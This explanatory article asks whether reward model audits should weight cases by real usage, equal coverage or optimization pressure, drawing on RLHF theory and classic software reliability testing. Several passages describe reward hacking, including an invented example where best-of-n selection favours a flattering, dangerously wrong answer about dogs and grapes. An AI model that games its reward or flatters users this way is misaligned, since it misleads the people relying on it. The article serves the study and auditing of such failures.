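# Should reward model audits follow real usage, equal coverage or optimization pressure?

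## What is a reward model, and which cases should an audit of it count?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to reflect how good the answer is. AI developers use these scores to improve chatbots and other language models by training them to give high-scoring answers more often and low-scoring answers less often. The policy is the language model that learns from the scores or has its answers selected by them. Because the policy shifts towards high-scoring answers, a mistake in the reward model can become a recurring fault in the finished product.

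An audit of a reward model compares the model's scores with a more trusted verdict, the reference judgement, on a sample of prompts and answers. The sample can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and answers, so the auditor has to decide which cases to include and how much each one counts. An auditor can give every category of case the same weight, weight cases by how often they occur in real use, or concentrate on the answers that training will push the language model towards. The same reward model can look good under one of these choices and bad under another.

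### Learning from comparisons

The standard way to train and use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a version in which developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people which of the two they prefer, and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. The labels used to train a reward model can also come from automatic checks or other language models, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test set for reward models.

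A person who picks one answer over another has not supplied a score, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

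where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the quantity

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

as small as possible on average over the labelled pairs. The penalty is heaviest where the rejected answer has by far the higher score.

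The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change the predicted preferences. A higher score on a cookery question than on a legal question therefore doesn't show that the cookery answer is better. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) counts this among the weaknesses of Bradley-Terry models, but describes these models as still the default.

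Some developers of the largest models have switched to generative reward models, which are language models that judge an answer by writing about it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes an unusual case in which the developers dropped separate scoring models for tasks that are hard to verify. They used the policy network itself as the judge and trained it to judge and answer at the same time.

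### What developers do with the scores

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of the reinforcement learning step. The developer presents the language model with a prompt, rates the answers it writes, and updates it so that higher-rated answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying. The policy π then learns to maximise the average, over prompts and its own answers, of

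r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this step. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The reward model learned from the reference model's answers, so the KL penalty keeps the policy near the region where the scores had some human backing. It forbids nothing, however. An answer with a high enough score pays for the distance. In practice, as Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, point out, developers estimate the penalty from samples and often clip extreme values for stability. Beyond the clip, further drift on a given answer costs nothing extra.

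In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's parameters. Developers also rank answers this way to filter data or to collect good examples for further training.

### What counts as an error

The simplest error is a wrong ranking, where the reward model reverses the order that the reference judgement gives two answers. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons that the reward model gets right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call it the primary metric for reward models in RLHF, largely because it requires only preference labels. An auditor who has reference scores g(x, y) can also measure the gap r(x, y) − g(x, y) for a single answer. A large positive gap on a bad answer is overscoring. Measuring the gap requires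 both scores to be on the same scale. The Bradley-Terry recipe does not guarantee this, so the auditor has to calibrate the scores first or use rankings instead.

Ranking accuracy can also hide problems, because it counts a pair as correct even when the reward model scores the better answer only slightly higher. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model's confidence in the better answer, measured as the Bradley-Terry probability, drops when a prompt contains typos or an answer changes format.

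Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Shang and colleagues worked out which answers become more probable under policy gradient methods, the usual family of algorithms for this kind of training. Roughly, an answer gains probability when its score beats the policy's current average, and it gains faster if the policy already produces it often. So an awful answer that the reward model scores as only poor does little damage, because it stays below the average. But a bad answer that outscores the good ones can become the policy's main output, which is the classic case of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

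Some errors even help. If the reward model scores a mediocre but common answer too low, it can stop the policy from settling on that answer. The proofs of this cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but an experiment with a real language model had similar results. Answers in the experiment had to meet two constraints, and giving half credit for meeting one could teach the model to meet only the easier one.

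The reference judgement can also be unreliable. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on earlier findings that in much preference data the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer. The label then reflects the labeller's discretion, so an auditor who counts every disagreement with it as an error is partly measuring the labeller's choices.

### One reward model, three error rates

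Whatever the definition of an error, an audit reports an average. Let ℓ(x, y) be the size of the error on one prompt and answer, and let D be a probability distribution over prompts and answers. The audit error is

Error(D) = Σ D(x, y) · ℓ(x, y)

summed over every prompt and answer (or over pairs of answers, if the errors are wrong rankings). The reward model determines ℓ. The auditor picks D, and no fact about the reward model alone settles which D is right. "This reward model is accurate" is for that reason an unfinished sentence.

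An equal-coverage audit sorts cases into categories and gives each the same total weight. Malik and colleagues' final score, for example, is an unweighted average over domains such as factuality, mathematics and safety, even though most of their prompts come from real conversations. A usage-weighted audit weights each kind of case by how often it occurs in use. This requires a probability distribution over the inputs a system will receive, which software testers call an operational profile. The remaining candidate for D puts the weight on the answers the policy will produce after training or selection.

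Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Can my dog eat grapes?" The typical answer is a plain no, with a warning that grapes can poison dogs. A rare answer is also correct but hedged, saying that the model is not entirely sure but does not think so. A third answer, which hardly ever appears, compliments the owner on being thoughtful, calls grapes a healthy treat, and talks confidently about vitamins. The table gives each answer invented scores between 0 and 1 and shows how much weight the answer receives under each choice of D, treating each answer as its own category.

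| Answer | Reference judgement | Reward model's score | Gap | Equal weight | Frequency in ordinary use | Frequency after best-of-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain no | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.900 | 0.37 |
| Hedged no | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.099 | about 0 |
| Flattering yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| **Average gap** | | | | **0.40** | **0.12** | **0.54** |

The three audits use the same scores but weight the answers differently. Weighted by ordinary use, the reward model looks respectable, because the dangerous, flattering answer appears only once in a thousand replies. Best-of-n selection with a thousand tries would pick that answer about 63% of the time, because it has the highest score and wins whenever it appears. With only sixteen tries, the average gap would be 0.11, slightly better than in ordinary use, because mild selection filters out the hedged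 answer and the flattering one seldom appears. The third distribution thus depends on the optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or selection moves the policy towards high scores. A policy that learned to give the flattering answer every time would bring the average gap to 0.8.

Rankings show a similar pattern. The reward model misorders two of the three possible pairs of answers, but when the starting policy writes two different answers to the question, the reward model misorders them only about one time in ninety.

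The scores in this example are made up, but tests have found the same weaknesses in real reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested several reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. All of them tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge, and accuracy fell when the correct answer carried the hedge. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models, which score answers in the same way, often disagree with the human majority over flattering, padded or vague replies. The effect of length is less predictable. Fein and colleagues found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones had overcorrected and scored them lower. The paragraphs on vitamins would therefore raise the flattering answer's score under the older model and lower it under those newer ones, so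 an auditor cannot assume that different reward models would teach the same answer.

### The policy supplies half of the input

The direct user of a reward model is a training or selection procedure. The dog's owner never sees a score. The procedure does use it, and it responds to a high score by producing or choosing more answers of that kind. This is where the comparison with ordinary usage testing runs into difficulty, because each input to the reward model has two parts:

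D(x, y) = p(x) · π(y | x)

An auditor can learn about p, the distribution of prompts, from customers. But their prompts only partly match the ones the reward model scores, because developers choose the prompts for reinforcement learning, and customers' own prompts reach the reward model directly only when the live product uses it to select responses. The other half, π(y | x), is the policy's distribution of responses to a prompt. It changes as the policy learns, partly in response to the reward model's mistakes.

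Tang and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop in which the policy drifts into regions where the reward model is less reliable, and optimization amplifies the errors there. They derive an upper limit on the harm by multiplying the reward model's error on its training data by a factor for how far the policy's inputs have moved from that data. They can split this factor into a part for prompts and a part for answers. The limit does not mean that the harm will occur, but it does mean that even a perfect log of customers' prompts would miss the shift in answers.

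Collecting more labels on the starting policy's answers does not solve this, as Ackermann and colleagues show. Human judgement is generally too complicated for the reward model to reproduce exactly, so training finds the parameters that best fit those answers. A later policy's answers are usually best fit by different parameters. Even unlimited labels on the old answers would only bring the reward model closer to the parameters that best fit the old answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, calls the difference in prediction quality between the two sets of answers the reward-model generalization gap.

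An audit can miss the gap for the same reason. Many test sets consist of fixed answers that other models wrote earlier. Razeghi, writing about audits of language models in general, points out that such a test set can't be used to measure how often a model would ask a clarifying question instead of answering, because nobody sampled that model's own replies. A reward model's scores on those replies are also unknown. When one network is both policy and judge, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, training changes both its replies and its scores, so an early audit can become outdated on both.

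Training may not find every overscored answer. Shang and colleagues prove, again in their simplified setting, that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect over a limited period of training. A string of gibberish with a high score may never matter if the policy never writes it. The answers worth auditing are those that a particular policy can reach with a particular amount of training, and an auditor can't identify them from the reward model alone.

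The direct remedy is to measure the reward model on-policy, meaning on answers that the policy itself produces. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this while training a small language model on mathematics problems, checking their reward model's scores against the answer key as the policy changed. They saw no sign of reward hacking in the main run. When they trained only on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the reward model became overconfident, so the choice of prompts still mattered. Their checks were easy because mathematics problems come with an answer key. The question about grapes has none, so somebody has to judge the new answers, and judge again after the policy changes.

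## How does software testing by usage work?

Usage-weighted testing began in software engineering, where testers, like reward model auditors, face far more possible inputs than they can run. Its best-known form comes from John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the idea to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues. They wanted tests to be as realistic as possible so that reliability measurements would reflect real use. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) made the operational profile a guide for the whole of development. He also argued that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will already have had the most testing.

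### From a list of operations to a set of tests

An operation, in Musa's sense, is a major task that a person or machine starts and that returns control to the system when it ends, such as forwarding a fax. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, give five steps for finding the probability of each operation. The tester first identifies everyone and everything that can start an operation, including administrators, other machines and the system itself. The tester then lists the operations each of them starts and asks an expert on each kind of user to check the list. Finally, the tester finds out how often each operation occurs and divides each rate by the total to get a probability. The rates come from system logs, field data on an earlier release, business records or the marketing department, or from estimates if none of those are available. A typical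 list has between twenty and several hundred operations and takes roughly half an hour of staff time per operation.

Musa's running example is Fone Follower, a call-forwarding service adapted from a real AT&T project. Subscribers enter the phone numbers where they expect to be at different times, and the service forwards their calls and faxes there. Unanswered voice calls go to the subscriber's pager, if there is one, and then to voicemail. *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering Maturity Model* (Musa, 1999) gives the probabilities below. The last column applies them to 3,000 tests drawn at random.

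| Operation | Probability | Expected number in 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 540 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 510 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 510 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 450 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 360 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 300 |
| Subscriber enters phone numbers | 0.10 | 300 |
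| Audit of part of the phone number database | 0.009 | 27 |
| Add a subscriber | 0.0005 | 1.5 |
| Delete a subscriber | 0.0005 | 1.5 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.003 |

Fax calls make up 15% of use, so Musa gave them 15% of the test cases. But random sampling can miss rare operations. With 3,000 draws, there is a 22% chance that no test adds a subscriber, and recovery from a hardware failure would almost certainly go untested. Musa therefore allocated tests by how critical each operation is as well as how often it occurs. Musa and Williams advise running every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical. Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, likewise call for special attention to critical features that people seldom use. A tester who adds rare cases by hand has to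 leave them out when estimating the failure rate, or reweight them, because they are then more common in the sample than in use.

Musa and Williams justify testing in proportion to use with a small example. A system has two operations, A with 90% of use and B with 10%. Each contains ten faults, and the team has ten hours, enough to find and fix ten faults. If the team splits the time equally, five faults remain in each operation, or 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 faults when weighted by use. Nine hours on A and one on B leave 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. That is better than an equal split, but the example doesn't quite support the rule, since spending all ten hours on A would leave only 1.0. Matching effort to use is a sensible way to find faults, though not always the best one. The stronger reason to do it is that it lets the tester measure something.

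### From test results to a failure rate

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, give the mathematics. Let Q(t) be the probability that the next use of the program is input t. This is the operational profile at its finest grain. The probability that a random use fails is

θ = Σ Q(t), summed over every input t on which the program fails

and the reliability over N uses, meaning the probability of getting through all of them without a failure, is

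R(N) = (1 − θ)^N

Suppose Fone Follower has two invented faults: it mishandles one fax call in fifty, and it fails every time it tries to recover from a hardware failure. Then θ = 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.000001 = 0.003001. The recovery fault adds only 0.000001 to θ, even though recovery never works. The chance of a hundred uses without a failure is about 74%, and the chance of a thousand is about 5%.

A tester doesn't know in advance which inputs fail, so θ has to come from a sample. The simplest estimate is the share of failures among tests drawn at random from Q. If no test fails, that estimate is zero, which is too good to be true, but the reliability formula still gives an upper limit. A program with θ = 0.003 would survive a thousand random tests only about 5% of the time. A clean run of a thousand tests is therefore fair evidence that θ is no higher than 0.003. For n tests without a failure,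 the limit at 95% confidence is the value of θ that solves

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 tests all pass, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.000998, or about one failure in a thousand uses. The 95% means that if the true rate were any higher, all 3,000 tests would pass less than one time in twenty. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, or about one in 630.

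The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Three thousand random draws from real use are as informative for a program with a trillion possible inputs as for one with a million. But one failure in a thousand is a modest guarantee, because a service that handles a million calls a day could still fail a thousand times a day.

A team can release software without a failure-free test run. Musa's teams set a target failure rate, fixed faults as they appeared, and tracked the ratio of the estimated failure rate to the target. Early in Fone Follower's system test, the ratio was close to 16. In theory, a team could consider release once the ratio fell to 1, but Musa waited for 0.5 to allow for error in the estimate.

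### Five-thousand-year faults

The classic evidence for weighting faults by use is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM. He traced each failure reported over several years in nine of the company's most widely used software products to its origin. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his data, grouped by the average time a user would run the software before encountering a given fault.

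| Average years of use before the fault causes a failure | Share of fixes | Share of failures that users meet |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

About a third of the faults each surfaced only once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing every fault in the two rarest classes would take 61.6% of the fixes and prevent 2.9% of the failures. The two most frequent classes accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. The pattern was stable across the nine products, with the rarest class making up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each.

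Dividing each class's share of fixes by its interval and rescaling to 100% reproduces the last column, so that column is not a separate observation. Its accuracy depends on how well Adams could estimate the intervals, which requires records of how much customers used the software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that such records are rare and that IBM had them because it charged customers by machine use. A lot of later argument relies on this one dataset from the era of rented mainframe time.

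But the argument against counting faults doesn't depend on the exact percentages, because repairing one frequent fault can help users more than repairing a hundred rare ones. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example. Removing a hundred faults that each surface once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

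The number of faults found in a module before release can be a misleading guide to how it will behave in use. In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) describe a case study of two releases of a major commercial system, in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that went on to show almost no faults in operation. Testers had probably worked hardest on those modules and removed their faults, while modules with few known faults may have had little testing. Fenton and Neil couldn't confirm this because they had no data on testing effort.

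How often a failure occurs doesn't measure how much harm it does. Frankl and colleagues state that they judge a fault's importance only by how much it contributes to unreliability, ignoring the consequences of failure. They suggest applying the same analysis separately to failures at each severity level. A tester could then, for example, report one limit for dropped calls and another for calls forwarded to a stranger.

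### What the bound assumes

The 3/n formula depends on how the tests are sampled, and the hardest requirement to meet is a profile that matches real use. If faxes make up 60% of a law office's traffic, the same program with the invented fax fault has a failure rate of 0.012 there, four times the rate under Musa's profile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testers have no method for predicting reliability in one environment from measurements in another. Testers usually can't give every input a probability, so they give one to each operation and then have to choose realistic inputs within it. A tester who gives fax calls their correct 15% but sends only one-page faxes still has the wrong profile.

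The bound also requires an accurate reference judgement. If the checker notices only half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no reported failures limit the rate of noticed failures to one in a thousand, and the true rate could be twice that. Running more tests doesn't remove this factor of two. False alarms also distort the result, because a checker who wrongly rejects one good result in a thousand will report about three failures in 3,000 tests of a perfect program.

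Tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 300 calls, each replayed ten times with trivial changes. If the ten replays always pass or fail together, the tester has only 300 tests' worth of evidence, and the limit is one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand. Tests can also depend on each other when a program remembers earlier inputs, so Frankl and colleagues treat a whole sequence of inputs, starting from a standard reset state, as one test.

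Finally, the system must stay the same, but a repair changes the program that the tests measured. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from earlier attempts to fix other failures. Littlewood and Strigini add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A cautious tester would restart the count of clean tests from zero after a repair, and would do the same for a reward model whenever its policy has changed, even if the reward model's own parameters have not.

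### Failure rates too low to test

Under the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many clean tests. This is feasible for a telephone service but not for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite the usual requirement for civil airliners, which is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even a critical system that only just met this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years.

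*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long a test of this kind would last. Its example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and one failure would still be very weak evidence about the failure rate.

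Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a long clean run. If the observer starts out with no idea of the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of no further failure during t is one half. A thousand hours of testing without failure therefore gives a 50% chance of another thousand without failure, and the same chance for a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing. Someone who tests for only a thousand hours can expect a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed that before testing.

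The other sources of evidence for that belief are also weak. A good track record adds only limited support. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if ten products built by the same method had all met their targets, an observer who started from ignorance should still give the eleventh a one in twelve chance of missing its own. Continued testing and fixing doesn't help much either. In their data on a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining faults increasingly resemble Adams's 5,000-year class.

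Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 16 days. They add that testers must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than running the program. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. A computer might run those in an afternoon, but a person who spent a minute judging each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

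## Does testing by usage beat coverage or fault-hunting?

Operational testing, which draws its tests at random from real use, can measure how often a program fails, but it is slow to find failures that users rarely encounter. A tester who suspects a weak spot could test it directly, and one with no suspicions could at least test every feature. Software engineers argued for about two decades over whether either approach beats random sampling. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the debate to two books of the late 1970s. One recommended random testing for a program's final tests, and the other called it "probably the poorest" way to design them.

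### Twenty-five chosen tests or thirty-two random ones

The main rival to random testing was partition testing, in which the tester divides all possible inputs into non-overlapping groups whose members should behave alike, called strata (or subdomains in software engineering), and runs at least one test from each. An equal-coverage audit does much the same with categories of prompts. If the inputs in each stratum either all failed or all passed, one test per stratum would find every fault. But *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) shows that establishing this uniformity amounts to proving whether the program is correct, which would make the tests unnecessary.

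Real strata are mixed. Let θ be the failure rate over all inputs, θᵢ the failure rate within stratum i, and nᵢ the number of tests there. The probability that n tests reveal at least one failure is

random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)^n

partition testing: 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random and partition testing by simulation. One simulation divided the inputs into 25 strata and ran one test in each. Each stratum had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. Partition testing did only slightly better, even though these conditions seem to favour it, and 32 random tests did as well on average as the 25 partition tests. If dividing up the inputs takes much work, random testing is the better choice.

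Hamlet and Taylor found this hard to believe and tried to overturn it. They varied the number of strata, the number of tests in each and the uniformity of the strata, but random testing stayed at least 80% as effective as stratified testing. But they noticed that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too often for released software.

They saw a larger effect when they made the failure-prone strata less likely to turn up in a random sample. Partition testing's chance of finding a failure rose from 68% to 71%, while random testing's fell from 58% to 48%. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, and that uniform strata matter much less. Covering every feature for the sake of coverage does not concentrate tests in this way. They proposed "suspicion testing" instead, with extra tests for code written by the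 least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, or code that its own designer is uneasy about. For a reward model, the extra tests might start with flattery, length and hedging.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were wrong.

### How a partition can hurt

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) used algebra instead of simulation and found that a partition can make testing much better or much worse. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, 50 of which fail, and the tester can run only ten tests. The tester divides the inputs into strata of 900 and 100. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure.

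| Ten tests | All failures in the small stratum | All failures in the large stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Random over all inputs | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Five in each stratum | 96.9% | 24.9% |
| Nine in the large, one in the small | 50.0% | 40.2% |

Splitting the tests equally works much better than random testing if the failures are in the small stratum, and worse if they aren't. The nine-to-one split matches the sizes of the strata and never does worse than random testing.

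Weyuker and Jeng had proved this kind of safety for strata of equal size with equal numbers of tests. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, generalised their results, and the outcome was a rule for strata of any size: make the number of tests proportional to the size of the stratum. The proof is short. If stratum i holds a share wᵢ of the inputs and gets n·wᵢ tests, then, because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean,

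(1 − θ₁)^w₁ × … × (1 − θₖ)^wₖ ≤ w₁(1 − θ₁) + … + wₖ(1 − θₖ) = 1 − θ

Raising both sides to the power n shows that the proportional tests are no more likely than random tests to miss every failure. Chen and colleagues report a later proof that no other allocation guarantees this for every program.

They count inputs, treating each as equally likely, but the same inequality holds if wᵢ is a stratum's share of use and the tester samples inputs within each stratum in proportion to how often they occur in use. Proportional sampling is then operational testing with the number of tests in each stratum fixed instead of random.

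Proportional sampling is safe, but it isn't much more powerful than random testing. In an experiment on published programs with planted errors, a refined version improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. Ntafos, one of the two researchers behind the 1984 simulations, complained that proportional sampling makes a stronger method behave like a weaker one. Chen and colleagues replied that partition testing isn't always the stronger method, and that they recommend proportional sampling to testers who have no information about where the failures are. A tester who has such information may do better with another allocation.

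### Seeking failure and seeking confidence

The 1984 comparison covered only how likely each method was to find a failure. Hamlet and Taylor argued that testing is also meant to build confidence in a program's daily performance. That requires ordinary inputs, whereas a tester looking for failures should choose peculiar ones. Tests designed to find failures are therefore poor evidence of how well a program performs in daily use.

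In their example, a tester runs one test in each of a hundred strata and all of them pass. If such tests are about as informative as random ones, the tester can be highly confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 25. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes millions of passing tests drawn from the operational profile, and a better choice of strata can't make up a difference that large.

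Fault-seeking tests also become less informative once programmers have repaired the faults they were built to expose, because passing those tests again is little evidence about any other fault. Similarly, a reward model just retrained on flattering answers may pass a flattery test perfectly and still be unreliable on ordinary questions about tax.

### What remains after the repairs

Frankl and colleagues changed the yardstick. Users receive the program after its repairs, so they compared testing methods by the failure probability that remains at that point. Their basic unit is the failure region, a set of failing inputs that a single repair removes. Let q be the probability that a random use lands in the region, and d the probability that a fault-seeking test does. After T tests there are two possibilities. If some test has hit the region, a programmer has repaired it and the remaining failure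 probability is zero. If every test has missed it, the failure probability is still q. For a program with one failure region, the expected failure probability is therefore

after fault-seeking tests: q(1 − d)^T

after operational tests: q(1 − q)^T

Fault-seeking wins if d is greater than q.

How well fault-hunting works depends heavily on the tester's judgement. The invented fax fault in Fone Follower has q = 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003. If a tester suspects the fax code and sends only faxes, d = 0.02, and after 100 tests the expected failure probability is about 0.0004, compared with 0.0022 after 100 operational tests. If the tester instead suspects the pager code and sends no faxes, d = 0, and the failure probability stays at 0.003 however many tests are run.

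Fault-seeking tests may also cost more to devise. If a budget buys T_D fault-seeking tests or T_R operational ones, and d and q are small, fault-seeking wins when

d · T_D > q · T_R

The fax-only tests are worth having as long as each costs less than about 6.7 operational tests.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, took the cost argument further by imagining a perfect systematic tester, with uniform strata and no repeated tests. To establish that a program works on 90% of its possible inputs, even this tester must spend less than about 4.1 times as long on each test as a random tester does. Otherwise random testing is expected to get there first. (They sampled all inputs equally, so the 90% is not a share of use.)

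That limit matters less for most reward model audits, because the time each test takes includes checking the result. If a person needs a minute to judge an answer, spending another ten seconds choosing a suspicious one makes the test only a sixth longer. The limit matters more for mathematics problems with an answer key, where checking takes almost no time. However, an answer that fools a reward model may also take a person longer to judge.

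### Finding more failures and leaving a worse program

With several failure regions, the expected failure probability is the sum of qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T over all regions after fault-seeking, and the sum of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T after operational testing. Fault-seeking still gives the lower expected failure probability if dᵢ is greater than qᵢ for every region. Frankl and colleagues call that a very strong assumption and construct a case in which it fails.

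Suppose a program has two strata, each containing one failure region. The region in the first stratum is rare in use but easy for the fault-seeking tester to hit. The region in the second is common in use, and the tester is not especially good at finding it. Let q be 0.0001 for the rare region and 0.01 for the common one. The tester runs 50 tests in each stratum. Each test in the first has a 20% chance of hitting the rare region, and each test in the second has a 1% chance of hitting the common one. These figures are illustrative, but the formulas are theirs.

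| 100 tests | Chance of finding at least one failure | Expected failure probability after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 64% | 0.0038 |
| Fault-seeking | over 99.9% | 0.0061 |

The fault-seeking tester almost certainly finds and repairs a fault, but the repair removes only one hundredth of the original failure probability. Operational testing does better because nearly every test has a 1% chance of hitting the fault that causes most failures, while the fault-seeking tester has used half the tests elsewhere. If a program has many faults in rarely used regions, the fault-seeking tester can keep finding and repairing them for months while users notice no difference. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

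Averages can hide another difference. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini (1998) modelled a population of programs because a tester does not know which faults a particular program contains. In one example, each program could have up to ten large faults, each causing a failure in 0.2% of uses, and up to twenty small ones, each causing a failure in 0.002%. Each large fault was present in 10% of programs and each small fault in 90%. A fault-seeking test had a 0.0135% chance of hitting each fault that was present, large or small.

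| Tests | Average failure rate, operational | Average failure rate, fault-seeking | Programs with a large fault left, operational | Programs with a large fault left, fault-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.00031 | 0.00078 | about 0 | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | about 0 | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 | about 0 | 1.2% |

The first fault-seeking test was slightly more likely to hit a fault than the first operational test, but it reduced the expected failure rate by less than a tenth as much. Operational testing removed the large faults early and then made slow progress on the small ones. Fault-seeking overtook it on average after about 16,000 tests, but even after twice that many, it left more than one program in a hundred with a large fault. A developer who releases only one program, or one reward model, may reasonably prefer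 operational testing despite its worse average, because it is less likely to leave a large fault.

Fault-seeking can also start ahead and then fall behind operational testing. In an example they admit is contrived, Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large failure region that the fault-seeking tester is good at finding and 19 small ones that the tester almost never hits. Fault-seeking leaves the more reliable program after 400 tests, but operational testing catches up at about 1,318 and is well ahead after 10,000. The example shows that "hunt first, then sample" is no safer as a general rule than the reverse, because the better method depends on which faults remain, which the tester doesn't know.

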